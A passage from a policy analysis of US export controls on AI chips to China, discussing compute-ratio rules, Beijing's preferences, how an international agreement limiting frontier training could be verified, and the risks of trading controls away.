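Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with China, wants a stricter rule that would stop sales whenever the advantage fell below 10 to 1. Both rules depend on an accurate count. Epoch AI's shares imply an advantage of 7 to 1, or just under 5 to 1 with rented compute included. At either ratio, both rules would block all sales.

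Phillips-Robins and Tan acknowledge that the count is difficult. Moolenaar would have the intelligence agencies estimate the ratio once a year, so a bad estimate could let through or block a whole year's orders. Any chips wrongly let through would stay in use long after the agencies corrected the estimate. Washington has to risk selling either too many chips or too few, and during a slowdown it should risk selling too few.

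A slowdown also creates a problem that the proposal wasn't designed to handle. Suppose the United States has eight times China's compute and each country uses half of its chips for research. If American laboratories then cut their research compute by three quarters, their advantage in research compute falls to 2 to 1, while the ratio of total compute stays at 8 to 1. A rule for a slowdown would have to track how each side uses its chips, which is much harder to observe than how many it owns.

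The plan has little appeal as an offer to Beijing. The chips China could buy would be no better than Huawei's, and a treaty that fixed the ratio at 8 to 1 would legally commit China to second place. The plan works better as a cap on whatever sales Washington decides to allow.

### What would Beijing want?

Beijing wants looser export controls and relief on high-bandwidth memory, according to Tech Trenches' *Why the US Wants an AI Deal With China*. Washington had licensed sales of up to 75,000 H200 chips to each buyer, but Beijing told Chinese companies to pause their orders.

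The choice makes sense if Beijing cares more about its own chip industry than about getting compute quickly. An H200 competes with Huawei's chips, while foreign memory lets Huawei finish more of them. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* made a similar point about the H20, arguing that the American hope of keeping China dependent on US technology conflicts with Beijing's drive for self-reliance.

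Chinese companies' priorities differ from Beijing's. ByteDance and Alibaba asked to send more than a million H200s to their data centres abroad, and Chinese buyers pay smugglers for Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. Blackwell chips or licensed rentals would therefore appeal strongly to the laboratories that a slowdown agreement would have to restrain. Beijing would still have to approve the agreement, and it could refuse chips that made the laboratories dependent on American goodwill.

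Tan argues that closing remote access would make chip licences more valuable, because Chinese companies would have fewer alternatives. The first months of the November rule should test this. If Beijing goes on blocking H200s while its laboratories lose their rented chips, it probably values self-sufficiency more than Tan assumes. To interest Beijing in a deal, Washington would then have to offer to loosen its controls on memory or chipmaking tools, which it has the strongest reasons to keep.

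### Could the same tools verify a limit?

Enforcing the controls already requires some of the information that an agreement would need. WiredGov's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), a comment from the British think tank Chatham House, explains that the Chip Security Act would make companies verify that AI chips remain in authorised places. The November rule makes suppliers keep records of how data centres check their customers, and applies to large amounts of computing power under one operator. These records can show where chips are, who uses them and how many work together.

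American records don't show what the chips are computing, so an agreement would need inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, or spot checks that rerun part of a declared training job. They also cover mostly American chips. China would have to declare its Ascend chips, and the United States would have to give Beijing comparable information about sites such as Colossus 2.

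*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty along these lines. The United States and China would lead a coalition that located existing chips and tracked new ones from the factory. Members would have to keep any group of more than 16 H100-equivalents in a monitored building. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval for those above 10^22.

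The treaty's limit of 16 chips is far lower than the 750 or so H100s in the November rule. At peak speed, 750 H100s could finish a banned run of 10^24 operations in about 16 days, while 16 would need two years. DeepSeek's R1 used about four times the banned amount, so the treaty would halt frontier training.

An agreement that only slowed frontier training could set a much higher limit, which would be easier to check. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compare eight proposed agreements and find that hidden data centres become the hardest problem as the limit falls. Satellites reliably find sites that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s. A site just below that size could complete 10^24 operations in little more than a day, but it would need over three years to reach 10^27, a limit that would catch only very large runs.

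*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that groups of around 5,000 chips at separate hidden sites could carry out a large training run together. Its proposal therefore relies mainly on tracking chips through the supply chain rather than on detecting secret data centres.

Tracking would work well for new American designs, because very few companies make the parts, but less well for chips that already exist. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch AI attributes another 1.12 million to China without naming the owners, and the rest belong to smaller companies or to owners it can't identify.

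China would have several reasons to refuse. A full list of its data centres would show Washington where its AI capacity was weakest and where to aim sanctions or sabotage. Owners who declared smuggled chips would be incriminating themselves, so Washington would probably have to promise not to punish them. Beijing also already distrusts American tracking technology. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to answer claims that the H20 chip contained hidden tracking or shut-off functions.

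Inspectors would also need access to SMIC and CXMT. Koopmanschap and Barten's model agreement would halt production at any factory that inspectors couldn't track. Beijing has spent years building these companies' factories so that no foreigner could stop them. American companies might be just as reluctant to admit Chinese inspectors. Scher and colleagues accept that verification could leak sensitive information and that their treaty would give up the American lead.

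Their treaty would keep export controls but aim them at countries outside the agreement. China would go from being the main target of the controls to helping enforce them. Beijing might find that easier to accept than a system in which it gave up secrets and stayed under sanctions. Washington would give up mostly status at first, and more once it began to relax the rules on chips.

### The case against trading

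The main objection to any trade is that the controls protect the compute advantage that, Parrack argues, gives the United States room to slow down. If Washington gave up that advantage in return for a promise, American laboratories would be relying on Beijing's word just when they had chosen to go slower.

How much this matters depends on the size of the sale. With a seven-month lead and American laboratories at half speed, China would need about 14 months to catch up if it kept its usual pace. By ChinaTalk's count of Chinese compute, selling a million H200s would cut that to about 11 months if China cheated from the first day, and selling two million would cut it to nine. If China kept its promise and worked at half speed too, the gap wouldn't close. A small, phased sale would therefore shrink the safety margin but not remove it, while large chip sales or the sale of lithography machines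 could permanently undermine it.

Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent* (2026) offers a reason to worry less about trading away the controls. It argues that if superintelligence isn't near, strict controls may cost American companies sales for little benefit. In February it read the evidence as showing that AI progress had levelled off, but that evidence is out of date. By September Amodei was reporting drastically faster progress, and Epoch AI's data showed neither that acceleration nor a plateau. Anyone who wants a slowdown because dangerous AI may be close can't rely on this argument anyway.

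Trading some controls away could also weaken the ones Washington kept. The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea give up sales to support the controls, and they would have less reason to do so if Washington might trade them for something it wanted from Beijing. Companies that expected the rules to loosen would wait to sell to their Chinese customers again instead of finding new ones.

Refusing to trade away the controls also has a drawback. Present controls don't give the US a long enough lead to run at half speed for two years, which would use up 12 months of lead if China kept its usual pace. Anthropic proposes tightening the controls first and negotiating from a longer lead. But new controls might provoke China to retaliate, and they would give Beijing even less reason to sign an agreement that preserved the gap.

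Washington could test such a trade on a small scale before deciding whether to make it. BIS could grant a few of the licences that data centres with large Chinese tenants now need, on condition that the tenants let inspectors check what they train. It would learn whether Beijing and any Chinese laboratory would accept such checks before any chips shipped.
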